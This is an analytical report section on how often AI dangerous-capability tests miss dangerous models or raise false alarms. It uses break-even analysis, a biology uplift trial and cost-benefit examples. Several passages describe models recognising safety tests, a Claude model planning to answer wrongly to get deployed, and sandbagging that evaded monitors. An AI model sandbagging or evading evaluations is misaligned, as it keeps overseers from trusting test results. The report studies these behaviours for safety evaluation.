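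METR (2026) also observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that further training might only make models better at evading monitors, and that ordinary pre-deployment testing could not rule this out. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for awareness of being tested.

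Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote on OpenAI's alignment site that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioral tests. Astra recognized tests so often that Apollo declined to treat its low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about its alignment. But in OpenAI's coding sessions, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, and it still had about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded the sessions in which either model mentioned being tested.

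A capability test measures what a model is able to do rather than what it chooses to do, so recognizing the test causes a miss only if the model also decides to hold back. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers on a biology test because a high score would prevent its deployment. It then guessed that the real test was of its ethics and answered correctly, so its suspicion made the result more accurate.

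If models do hold back, even a small proportion of them can undermine a large test. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned one misbehaves on 1% of tasks at random, 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can tell tests from real use, the tests leave the odds even. If only one misaligned assistant in ten can tell the difference, the odds after a clean run are about 1 to 10, and further tests will not lower them.

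### How the sources combine

Let *e* be the share of dangerous models whose danger the testers' methods would never bring out, however long they tried. Let *s* be the chance that too few trials cause the testers to miss one of the others. Then

*m* = 1 − (1 − *e*) × (1 − *s*)

With an elicitation failure rate of 20% and a sampling miss rate of 12.2%, the overall miss rate is about 30%. The table uses Kaur's harm rate of 1 in 1,000 for models whose danger testers can elicit.

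| Elicitation failures (*e*) | Miss rate with 520 prompts | With 2,100 prompts | With unlimited prompts | Prompts needed for 32.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59% | 12% | 0% | about 1,130 |
| 10% | 63% | 21% | 10% | about 1,400 |
| 20% | 68% | 30% | 20% | about 1,900 |
| 30% | 72% | 39% | 30% | about 3,500 |
| 40% | 76% | 47% | 40% | no number is enough |

A developer with 520 prompts should therefore first add more. With 2,100 prompts and an elicitation failure rate of 30%, it would do better to spend the money on elicitation, because more prompts can't bring the miss rate below 30%. Like elicitation failure, sandbagging raises the miss rate. If sandbagging succeeds for 5% of the dangerous models that testers would otherwise have a chance of catching, a miss rate of 30% becomes 33%, which is enough to make testing worse than the default in the running example.

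The formula treats elicitation as all or nothing, but weak elicitation may only make harmful outputs rarer. If it halves the harm rate to 1 in 2,000, the sampling miss rate with 2,100 prompts rises from 12% to 35%. More prompts do help in that case, and doubling their number brings the miss rate back to 12%.

A second team of testers helps most if it works differently from the first. Suppose each team uses 2,100 prompts and misses 30% of dangerous models, including 20% that it misses because it fails to elicit the dangerous capability. The developer flags a model if either team does. If both teams use the same methods and fail to elicit the capability in the same models, the miss rate falls only to 21%. If all their failures are unrelated, it falls to 9%. Either way, the developer also gets both teams' false alarms.

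### Plausible ranges for the miss rate

These ranges for *m* combine the evidence with judgment about what is missing. The first three rows assume that the model isn't sandbagging.

| Setting | Too few trials | Failed elicitation | Range for *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers fine-tune the model and run at least 2,100 independent trials | 0–12% | 5–20% | 5–30% |
| Testers mostly use prompts, and compare a score on a set of questions with a pass mark | 0–11% | 20–40% | 20–47% |
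| Testers mostly use prompts, and look for rare harmful outputs in 520 to 2,100 trials | 12–59% | 20–40% | 30–76% |
| The model sandbags, and testers train it on correct demonstrations | not separated | not separated | 10–50% |
| The model sandbags, and testers only prompt and observe it | not separated | not separated | 50–100% |

The figures for misses caused by too few trials are calculated, but they depend on assumptions about the model. For rare outputs, they assume a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100 these misses almost disappear, and at 1 in 10,000 they take up nearly the whole range. For question sets, the upper figure assumes a model that is only slightly above the threshold on a 60-question test.

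The elicitation figures are judgment calls. They include a substantial allowance for failure because retests show that skilled teams at leading companies have obtained less than half the score someone else got from the same model. The allowance isn't very high because none of those gaps is known to have hidden a real danger. A reader who thinks it takes less effort to elicit good performance from today's models than from those of 2024 could reasonably halve the figures, and one who worries about well-funded attackers could raise them.

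The sandbagging rows are based on a few measurements. AISI's testers missed half of a very small number of sandbaggers, and OpenAI's monitors caught few or none of Astra's sandbagged answers when the model was trying to avoid detection. Training on a demonstration worked on both models in AISI's main round, but two successes out of two are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%, so the upper limit of 50% is a judgment too. These rows apply only to models that sandbag. If one dangerous model in twenty sandbagged and always escaped detection, an overall miss rate of 20% would rise to 24%.

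Developers could replace some of this judgment with measurement. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability. Running the usual test on it many times would show how often the test reveals the capability. The result would overstate how often the test works if the reference model cooperated and the model being assessed did not, but it would still be better than a guess. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish the rate.

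## How often capability tests raise a false alarm

The counterpart to Kaur's positive control for false alarms is a reference model that testers know lacks the dangerous capability. A weak model is easy to find, but testers learn little from it because it scores badly on everything. They need a model that scores well and still couldn't help anyone do serious harm, and the surest way to identify one is to see what people can do with it. The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Most of the other evidence is about what developers do when they can't tell whether a model is dangerous.

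### Why a harmless model can score highly

A capability test measures a stand-in for harm, such as how well a model answers expert questions. Someone trying to make a pathogen also needs materials, practical lab skills and the judgment to notice when an experiment is going wrong. A model that answers the questions well may provide little help with these other needs.

Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, described the same problem in tests of manipulation and hacking. Misleading a novice can be trivially easy, while misleading an expert can be very hard, and it wasn't clear how much expertise a real attacker would have to overcome. Duvenaud's team at Anthropic also considered thresholds that combined several skills, such as hacking, planning and social engineering, but concluded that it couldn't justify them.

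Anthropic is also increasingly concerned that results from its DNA-screening test are weak evidence of whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test from future system cards.

A pass mark can also be too low to separate one frontier model from another. On the virology questions with images, Anthropic counts a score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 0.221. The four models that Anthropic compared in July 2026 scored between 0.45 and 0.59, so the test raises a false alarm for any of them that is harmless.

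The false-alarm rate also depends on how testers combine results. Suppose four independent tests each flag 10% of harmless models. If one alarm is enough, the developer flags 34% of harmless models. If it requires at least three, it flags 0.4%. Real tests overlap, so the gap would be smaller. Some reporting choices also guard against misses but make false alarms more likely. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model, and OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers.

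### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

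The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The organizers set goals but provided no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

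The team's preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the table, P is the probability of a result at least as favorable to AI as the one observed if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
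| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Among all participants, none of the differences between AI users and non-users was significant. AI users did slightly worse on the main outcome but had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

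After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that it helps at all at 85.5%.

The participants' experience was consistent with a modest benefit. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

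On written tests, models of the same generation looked much more dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems solved on a computer, with or without AI. Access to AI raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), taking accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology questions that Anthropic also uses, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, while experts without AI scored 0.222. The leading model alone had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on those questions.

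AI therefore more than tripled novices' accuracy on written problems, while the best estimate for laboratory tasks is a 1.4-fold gain. The two ratios aren't fully comparable, because 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and that rate can't triple. Even so, a developer that judged these models by written answers alone would probably have overestimated how much they help in a laboratory.

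A harmless model can also score well by using information that an attacker could find without it. In an exception to Zhang and colleagues' other results, novices with AI scored 0.534 on a long virology design task, and those without it scored 0.582. The researchers had given both groups the key published paper, which may have left little for AI to add. This result is less reliable than the others because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

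Written tests from 2025 gave mixed results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's o3 model, which was also in the laboratory trial, beat the average human score of 40% on virology troubleshooting. But on finding errors in laboratory protocols, o3 scored below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates. Whether a developer flagged o3 could therefore depend on which test it used.

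Anthropic had already raised an alarm about another model in the trial, Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, and released it under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon but did not have to make anything work in a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 participants who had up to two days for the task.

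### Why the null result doesn't prove the alarms false

The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a large effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a miss rate of about 64% for a doubling of the odds of success and about 27% for a tripling. It would have needed about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

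Kaur's likelihood ratio shows how little a null result from such a trial should change anyone's mind. If AI made no difference, about 95% of such trials would find nothing significant. If AI doubled the odds of success, 64% would still find nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.67. Someone who thought no effect and a doubling equally likely before the trial should still put the chance of a doubling at 40% after a null result. For a tripling, the same calculation gives 22%. The actual counts are stronger evidence against a benefit than the null result alone, because the AI group did slightly worse, but the 95% interval still includes a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate.

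A modest benefit may also be enough to make an AI model dangerous. In the bioterrorism model discussed earlier, the annual risk without the AI capabilities was 0.15%, and an average epidemic killed about 1.4 million people. If a 1.42-fold gain in the laboratory raised that risk in proportion, which is a strong assumption, it would add nearly 900 expected deaths a year.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might use AI better than the participants did, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for the model to analyze. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

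The trial also doesn't settle the question for later models, because it began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. In an exercise with the much newer Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired biologists with AI specialists to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model. The result is impressive, but it again comes from a written exercise, and the biologists had doctorates.

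CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. This is evidence that people with relevant skills may try to misuse models, but it doesn't show how much the models would have helped these scientists, or whether they would have helped a novice.

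### Precautions when danger can't be ruled out

Developers often apply safeguards without concluding that a model is dangerous. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 in 2025 and with Mythos 5.1. In July 2026 it treated Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, because Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models it had treated the same way.

In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new types of weapon. It still gave the model the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

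OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to hacking. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached this threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, concluded that Astra had reached it. This was probably the same model, in which case OpenAI itself judged the August alarm to be correct.

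A rule of taking precautions unless danger can be ruled out lowers the miss rate by raising the false-alarm rate. In the running example, suppose the test has three possible results:

| Result | Share of dangerous models | Share of harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear alarm | 70% | 10% |
| Inconclusive | 20% | 30% |
| Clear pass | 10% | 60% |

If the developer releases models with inconclusive results, its miss rate is 30%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and its expected loss is $17.9 million. If it applies the precaution to them instead, the miss rate falls to 10% and the false-alarm rate rises to 40%. On average, the extra false alarms cost $5.7 million and the avoided misses save $10 million, so the expected loss falls to $13.6 million.

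In this example, an inconclusive result justifies the precaution only if such results are at least 0.38 times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. The ratio here is 0.67, so the precaution is justified. If 60% of harmless models gave inconclusive results, the ratio would be 0.33, and the developer should release models with inconclusive results.

At the extreme, a developer can't rule out danger for any model, so it flags them all. The false-alarm rate is then 100%, and the test costs money without changing what the developer does. Anthropic may be close to this point for CB-1. It ran only automated tests on Opus 5, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials.

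A developer can reduce the loss from such a rule by making its safeguards more precise. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. These false positives were requests that the safeguards wrongly blocked, not models that a test wrongly flagged, so the change lowers *D*, the loss from a needless precaution, but does not change *f*.

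Changing the definition of danger can also change *f*. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), objected that Anthropic had made its threshold for novel weapons harder to cross. Previously, a model crossed it by giving attackers significant help; now it must be able to replace scarce experts. Fewer models will set off an alarm under the new definition, but some that pass may still give attackers significant help.

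### Why most alarms can be false

In the running example, 73% of alarms are false even though the test flags only 10% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The test flags 35 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the harmless ones, so 95 of its 130 alarms are false.

Testing still saves money. Without the test, the developer would apply the precaution to all 1,000 models, 950 of which are harmless. With the test, the developer skips the precaution for 855 of the harmless models, which saves $17.1 billion. The 15 dangerous models the test misses cost $15 billion and the tests cost $1 billion, which leaves a gain of $1.1 billion, or $1.1 million per model.

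Acting on an alarm also makes sense, because a flagged model has a 27% chance of being dangerous and the precaution is worthwhile at any chance above about 2%. The developer should act on alarms unless more than about 98% of them are false.

With the miss rate fixed at 30%, the share of false alarms and the gain from testing change with *f* as follows:

| False-alarm rate (*f*) | Share of alarms that are false | Average gain over the default |
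|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | $2.1 million |
| 10% | 73% | $1.1 million |
| 15.8% | 81% | none |
| 30% | 89% | −$2.7 million |
| 50% | 93% | −$6.5 million |

The share of false alarms doesn't determine whether testing pays. In the last example, the developer applied the precaution after inconclusive results, and 89% of alarms were false. Testing still gained $5.4 million because the test missed only 10% of dangerous models. A test that missed 30% but had the same share of false alarms would lose $2.7 million.

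The share of alarms that are false also depends heavily on the prior. For the original test, it would be 12.5% at a prior of 50% and about 97% at a prior of 0.5%. A record of mostly false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that the test is bad.

A long run of false alarms can still do damage if it leads people to ignore the next one. The calculation assumes that the developer applies the precaution after every alarm, which may be hard to keep doing when nearly three out of four are false, particularly if each one delays a product.

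### Plausible ranges for the false-alarm rate

These ranges for *f* apply to harmless models at or near the frontier. A developer could report a much lower rate by including small models that would never set off an alarm, but this wouldn't make the test more accurate for the frontier models, where the decisions matter.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Range for *f* | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A controlled trial finds that the model significantly improves people's performance at realistic tasks | 5–10% | design of the trial, plus judgment |
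| Several written tests, taken together, suggest dangerous capability | 10–50% | judgment |
| The developer can't rule out danger | 50–100% | developers' practice, plus judgment |

The 5% in the first row is the usual significance level, which limits how often a trial flags a model that makes no difference. The range extends to 10% because a trial can also detect a real benefit that is too small to be dangerous. A very large trial would detect such benefits more often, unless a benefit had to exceed some minimum size to be flagged.

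A false-alarm rate of 10% to 50% is defensible for a developer that relies on written tests and weighs the results together. The lower end is plausible if harmless models usually fall short of experts on at least some of the tests, as o3 did on laboratory protocols. The upper end allows for the gap between written tests and laboratory work in 2025. A reader who takes the laboratory trial as good evidence that those models were harmless could reasonably choose a higher rate. One who thinks even a modest benefit is dangerous would choose a lower rate, because they would count some of the apparent false alarms as correct.

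The range in the last row is high because Anthropic has treated one recent model after another as having CB-1 capabilities, so any harmless models among them were flagged too. If none were harmless, there were no false alarms.

Almost none of this has been measured, because researchers have no set of models known to be harmless. Even if a better trial proved that the alarm about Opus 4 was false, that would be one false alarm among an unknown number of harmless models. Only the 5% figure in the table has a firm basis, since researchers set it when they design a trial.

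## Do the plausible error rates straddle the break-even point?

In the running example, the break-even miss rate is 32.2%. Suppose the developer knows only that its test misses between 20% and 60% of dangerous models, an invented range about as wide as some of the real ones. Testing is $6.1 million better than the default at a 20% miss rate and $13.9 million worse at 60%. The range straddles the break-even point, so the developer can't yet tell whether to test.

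That verdict also depends on the prior, the losses and the test cost, none of which the developer knows exactly. To check it, the developer fixes the decision and the default action, calculates the break-even point and compares it with the plausible range of error rates. The developer then varies the other inputs one at a time, in pairs and all together to see whether the verdict holds. Doctors and regulators have used versions of each step.

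### Fixing the decision

A small change in the options being compared can reverse the answer. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) compared three ways of handling fever in rural Burkina Faso: treat every patient for malaria, treat none, or treat only those who test positive on a rapid test. The World Health Organization recommended testing. The researchers calculated Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for each age group and season, first counting only deaths and then adding the price of the test and the drugs.

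| Age and season | Chance of malaria | Testing is best between (deaths only) | Best choice (deaths only) | Best choice (with costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, dry | 3.2% | 0.08% and 3.1% | treat | treat |
| Under 5, rainy | 63% | 0.2% and 3.2% | treat | treat |
| 5 and over, dry | 1.7% | 1.8% and 89.9% | neither | neither |
| 5 and over, rainy | 25% | 3% and 60.9% | test | neither |

Testing was the best choice in one of four cases, and only when costs were ignored. The test cost €0.71, but for older patients in the rainy season it was worth using only below €0.64. With a drug combination that cost €0.14 per patient instead of €2, the best choice for those patients was to treat them all without testing. Low-cost safeguards likewise weaken the case for running a capability test.

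Two verdicts in the deaths-only column are also very close. In the dry season, the chance of malaria is within 0.1 percentage points of a threshold for both age groups, so testing would be the best choice if the estimate were slightly off.

The developer also has to decide which models the calculation covers. Snowsill's *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of diagnostic tests* shows that a test can look worthwhile for a mixed group of patients when it isn't worthwhile for any of the subgroups. In the running example, suppose 80% of a developer's models are minor updates with a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, and the other 20% are major releases with a 24% chance. The average is 5%, and at 5% a test that misses 30% of dangerous models looks worthwhile. But that test is worth using only for priors between 0.43% and 5.35%, and both groups fall outside that range. The developer should release the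 minor updates and apply the precaution to the major releases, without testing either.

### Setting the range beside the break-even point

US regulators have official guidance on break-even analysis in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the circular, an agency that can't put a value on an important benefit should work out how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. This instruction comes from the 2003 version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a revised version took effect in March 2024, but the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

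Sunstein (2014) wrote about the practice in *The Limits of Quantification*, after running the White House office that reviews regulations. One of his examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. For the rule to break even, the benefits the department couldn't measure, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, would have to be worth at least $150 million, and perhaps as much as $355 million. The department approved the rule without making this comparison formally.

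Sunstein argues that a break-even figure is most useful when the analyst can put an upper or lower bound on the unknown quantity. Without a bound, the analyst can say only that the rule is worth its cost if the benefit exceeds a certain amount, which Sunstein calls a conditional justification. A capability test whose miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100% would have only this kind of justification.

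Medical statisticians compare an estimate's margin of error with its "invariant interval", the range of values that would leave the recommendation unchanged. If the whole margin of error lies inside that interval, the recommendation is robust to errors in that estimate. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* calculates how far each piece of evidence on preventing accidents to young children at home could shift before a different intervention became the best one. In the running example, testing is the right choice from 0% to 32.2%, and a range of 20% to 60% extends well beyond that interval.

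People who estimate the range of plausible error rates shouldn't know the break-even point beforehand. *On the use of the not-at-random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure*, a paper on missing data in medical studies, gives this advice for "tipping points", the values at which a study's conclusion would change. The advice applies both to the experts who judge which values are plausible and to the investigators who question them. If a developer's staff want to keep or drop the test and know that the break-even rate is 32.2%, they could easily skew their estimates.

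The table shows how the verdict on the 20% to 60% range depends on the loss from a missed danger, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Loss from a missed danger (*L*) | Default action | Testing with a miss rate of 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Below $72.5 million | release | never pays |
| $72.5 million to $145 million | release | straddles |
| $145 million to $537 million | release up to $380 million, then precaution | pays throughout |
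| $537 million to $1,610 million | precaution | straddles |
| Above $1,610 million | precaution | never pays |

The break-even miss rate peaks at about 85%, at $380 million. In a band around that amount, testing is worthwhile at every plausible miss rate, so the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate of it.

A wrong guess about the miss rate costs far more in the upper straddling band than in the lower one. At *L* = $100 million, in the lower band, testing does $1.1 million better than the default if the test misses 20% of dangerous models and $0.9 million worse if it misses 60%. Testing can lose at most $2.9 million there, the cost of the test and its false alarms, because the developer would have released the dangerous models anyway. At *L* = $1,600 million, in the upper band, testing does only $0.1 million better than the default at a 20% miss rate and $31.9 million worse at 60%.

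### Varying the other inputs

The example starts at *L* = $1,000 million, in the upper straddling band. Changing one input at a time shows which changes would move it out of that band.

| Input | Starting value | Testing pays throughout | Testing never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a missed danger (*L*) | $1,000 million | $145 million to $537 million | below $72.5 million or above $1,610 million |
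| Prior (*p*) | 5% | 0.75% to 2.75% | below 0.37% or above 7.8% |
| Loss from a needless precaution (*D*) | $20 million | $36 million to $200 million | below $13 million or above $411 million |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 10% | at no value | above 42% |
| Test cost (*c*) | $1 million | at no value | above $7.1 million |

A cheaper test or fewer false alarms can't make testing worthwhile across the whole range of plausible miss rates. Even a free test with no false alarms would have a break-even miss rate of only 38%, well below the range's upper end of 60%. Changing any one of the other three inputs by a factor of two or less can make testing either worthwhile or a mistake across the whole range. The result is slightly more sensitive to *D* than to the other two, and cutting *D* by about a third is enough to make testing a mistake across the range.

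Varying two inputs at once often reveals more than varying one. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) did this for three defenses against hijackers who want to crash an airliner into a building. They varied the loss from an attack between $10 billion and $200 billion, and the share of the risk that each defense removes. They calculated how likely an attack that would succeed without the defense would have to be each year for the defense to be worth its cost.

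| Defense | Annual cost | Extra risk removed | Break-even chance of attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier at the cockpit door | $13.5 million | 3% to 15% | 0.1% to 4.5% |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 1% to 4% | 0.3% to 22% |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 0% to 2% | at least 30% |

Air marshals are clearly not worth their cost, even without a good estimate of the threat. To break even, they would need an attack about every three years on the most favorable figures and more than two a year on the middle figures, which is far more than anyone observes. The barrier is worth buying even on the least favorable figures if an attack would otherwise succeed more than once in 22 years. For armed pilots, the answer depends on which combination of figures in the table is right.

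A similar table for the running example gives the break-even miss rate for three priors and three values of *L*. The words in brackets are the verdict for a miss rate of 20% to 60%.

| Prior | *L* = $200 million | *L* = $1,000 million | *L* = $5,000 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none (never pays) | 70% (pays) | 34% (straddles) |
| 5% | 71% (pays) | 32% (straddles) | 6% (never pays) |
| 20% | 34% (straddles) | 7% (never pays) | 1% (never pays) |

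The verdicts repeat along the diagonals because they depend mainly on the product of the prior and *L*, which is the expected loss from releasing the model untested. Two people can therefore reach the same verdict even if one thinks danger is more likely and the other thinks it would be worse.

The analysis also needs to vary the two error rates together. *Cost-effectiveness of cerebrospinal biomarkers for the diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease* maps every pair of error rates at which a new test would be worth its cost, at each of four levels of disease prevalence. In the running example, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% lowers the break-even miss rate to 24.6%. Raising it to 50%, the top of the range for written tests, lowers the break-even miss rate to 17%, so even a test that misses only 20% of dangerous models is not worth running.

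Finally, suppose all the inputs vary at once, and the prior, *L* and *D* can each be half, equal to or double the starting value. Of the 27 combinations, testing is worthwhile across the whole miss range in 10 and nowhere in the range in another 10. In the other seven, the range straddles the break-even point. Changing the inputs by a factor of two either way, which is modest for estimates of a catastrophe, is therefore enough to produce any of these three results.

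Researchers with better data can give each input a probability distribution, then recalculate the result thousands of times with values drawn from those distributions. Stewart and Mueller (2011) did this for full-body airport scanners in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology*. On average, the scanners were worth their cost if they faced more than one attack every two years. For 90% certainty that they were worth it, the rate had to exceed 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year, which is three to seven times as high.

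### Biological misuse by novices

A developer is about to release a frontier model that might help novices make a known pathogen. It can release the model as it is, add safeguards, or withhold it. The dollar figures below use Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion as a stand-in for what society gains from such a company's models.

| Input | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | three months | a rival then releases an equally capable model |
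| Harm from a capable model without safeguards | $10 billion, $50 billion or $100 billion a year | forecasts |
| Safeguards | stop 80% of the harm and cost $170 million (1% of revenue) | assumption |
| Withholding | stops all the harm and costs $840 million (5% of revenue) | assumption |
| Prior | 5%, 20% or 50% | judgment |
| Miss rate | 20% to 47% | testers mostly use prompts and compare a score with a pass mark |
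| False-alarm rate | 10% | low end of the range for written tests |
| Test cost | $5 million, with no delay to the launch | METR's budget |

The $10 billion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert and counts only the minimum number of deaths. The $100 billion is the central estimate in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the paper's model, and at the median they thought the AI capabilities would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. At the same value per death, that increase comes to about $50 billion.

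Using these forecasts for a single release assumes that for three months this model is the only one of its kind.

The benefits of a dangerous model matter here, because withholding a capable model loses its benefits too. *L* is therefore the harm that the precaution prevents minus the losses it causes. In the running example, *L* is so much larger than *D* that a dangerous model's benefits hardly matter.

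The table gives separate break-even miss rates for deciding whether to add safeguards and whether to withhold a model that already has them.

| Prior | Safeguards, $10 billion | Safeguards, $50 billion | Safeguards, $100 billion | Withholding, $50 billion | Withholding, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (pays) | 29% (straddles) | 14% (never pays) | 25% (straddles) | 68% (pays) |
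| 20% | 32% (straddles) | 6% (never pays) | 3% (never pays) | 84% (pays) | 55% (pays) |
| 50% | 8% (never pays) | 1% (never pays) | 1% (never pays) | 32% (straddles) | 14% (never pays) |

It is fairly clear that the developer should add safeguards to every model without waiting for a test, unless the prior and the harm are both near the bottom of their ranges.

If a positive test would lead to withholding the model, the value of testing depends on the assumed harm and the prior probability that the model has the capability. If the harm is $10 billion a year, the safeguards leave $500 million of it over the three months, and withholding the model would cost a further $670 million. Withholding wouldn't be worthwhile even if the model certainly had the capability, so a test can't help. At $50 billion or $100 billion a year, depending on the prior, testing is worthwhile across the plausible error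 rates, the rates straddle the break-even point, or testing is never worthwhile.

The middle case, with a prior of 20% and harm of $50 billion a year, looks like a comfortable win for testing. This is how far each input could move before the win disappeared:

| Input | Assumed value | Testing pays throughout | Testing never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of withholding, as a share of revenue (reverses most easily)** | 5% | 2.8% to 9.3% | below 1.8% or above 10.8% |
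| Annual harm | $50 billion | $24 billion to $115 billion | below $21 billion or above $252 billion |
| Prior | 20% | 7% to 41% | below 4.7% or above 62% |
| Harm that gets past the safeguards | 20% | 10% to 46% | below 8% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | up to 35% | above 54% |
| Test cost | $5 million | up to $140 million | above $239 million |

The answer is most sensitive to the cost of withholding. Changing that cost by less than a factor of two in either direction would change the answer, and the 5% used to estimate it is a guess. Nobody outside a company knows how much of its revenue depends on its newest model, and revenue is only a rough guide to what society would lose. The safeguards matter almost as much. If they stopped just over 90% of the harm instead of 80%, testing would no longer be worthwhile throughout the range.

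The harm estimate is even more uncertain than the gap between $50 billion and $100 billion suggests. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a central estimate of 14,000 annual deaths with the AI capabilities, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The central estimate appears to be a median, but the break-even formula requires an average, which is higher because of a few very bad possibilities. If the spread is roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the average is about four times the median. The extra harm would then be around $400 billion a year, and the break-even miss rate in the middle case would fall from 84% to about 12%. On those figures, the developer should withhold the model without testing it, so using the average instead of the median can reverse the answer even if the biological assumptions stay the same.

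The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some evidence about the prior for models from mid-2025. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* defines its laboratory threshold as a trial in which AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize influenza. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group's success rate on the three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a standard 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 points. That interval excludes a ten-point gain, so those models probably fell short of the threshold. The comparison is rough because most participants were still undergraduates and the virus they tried to make was harmless.

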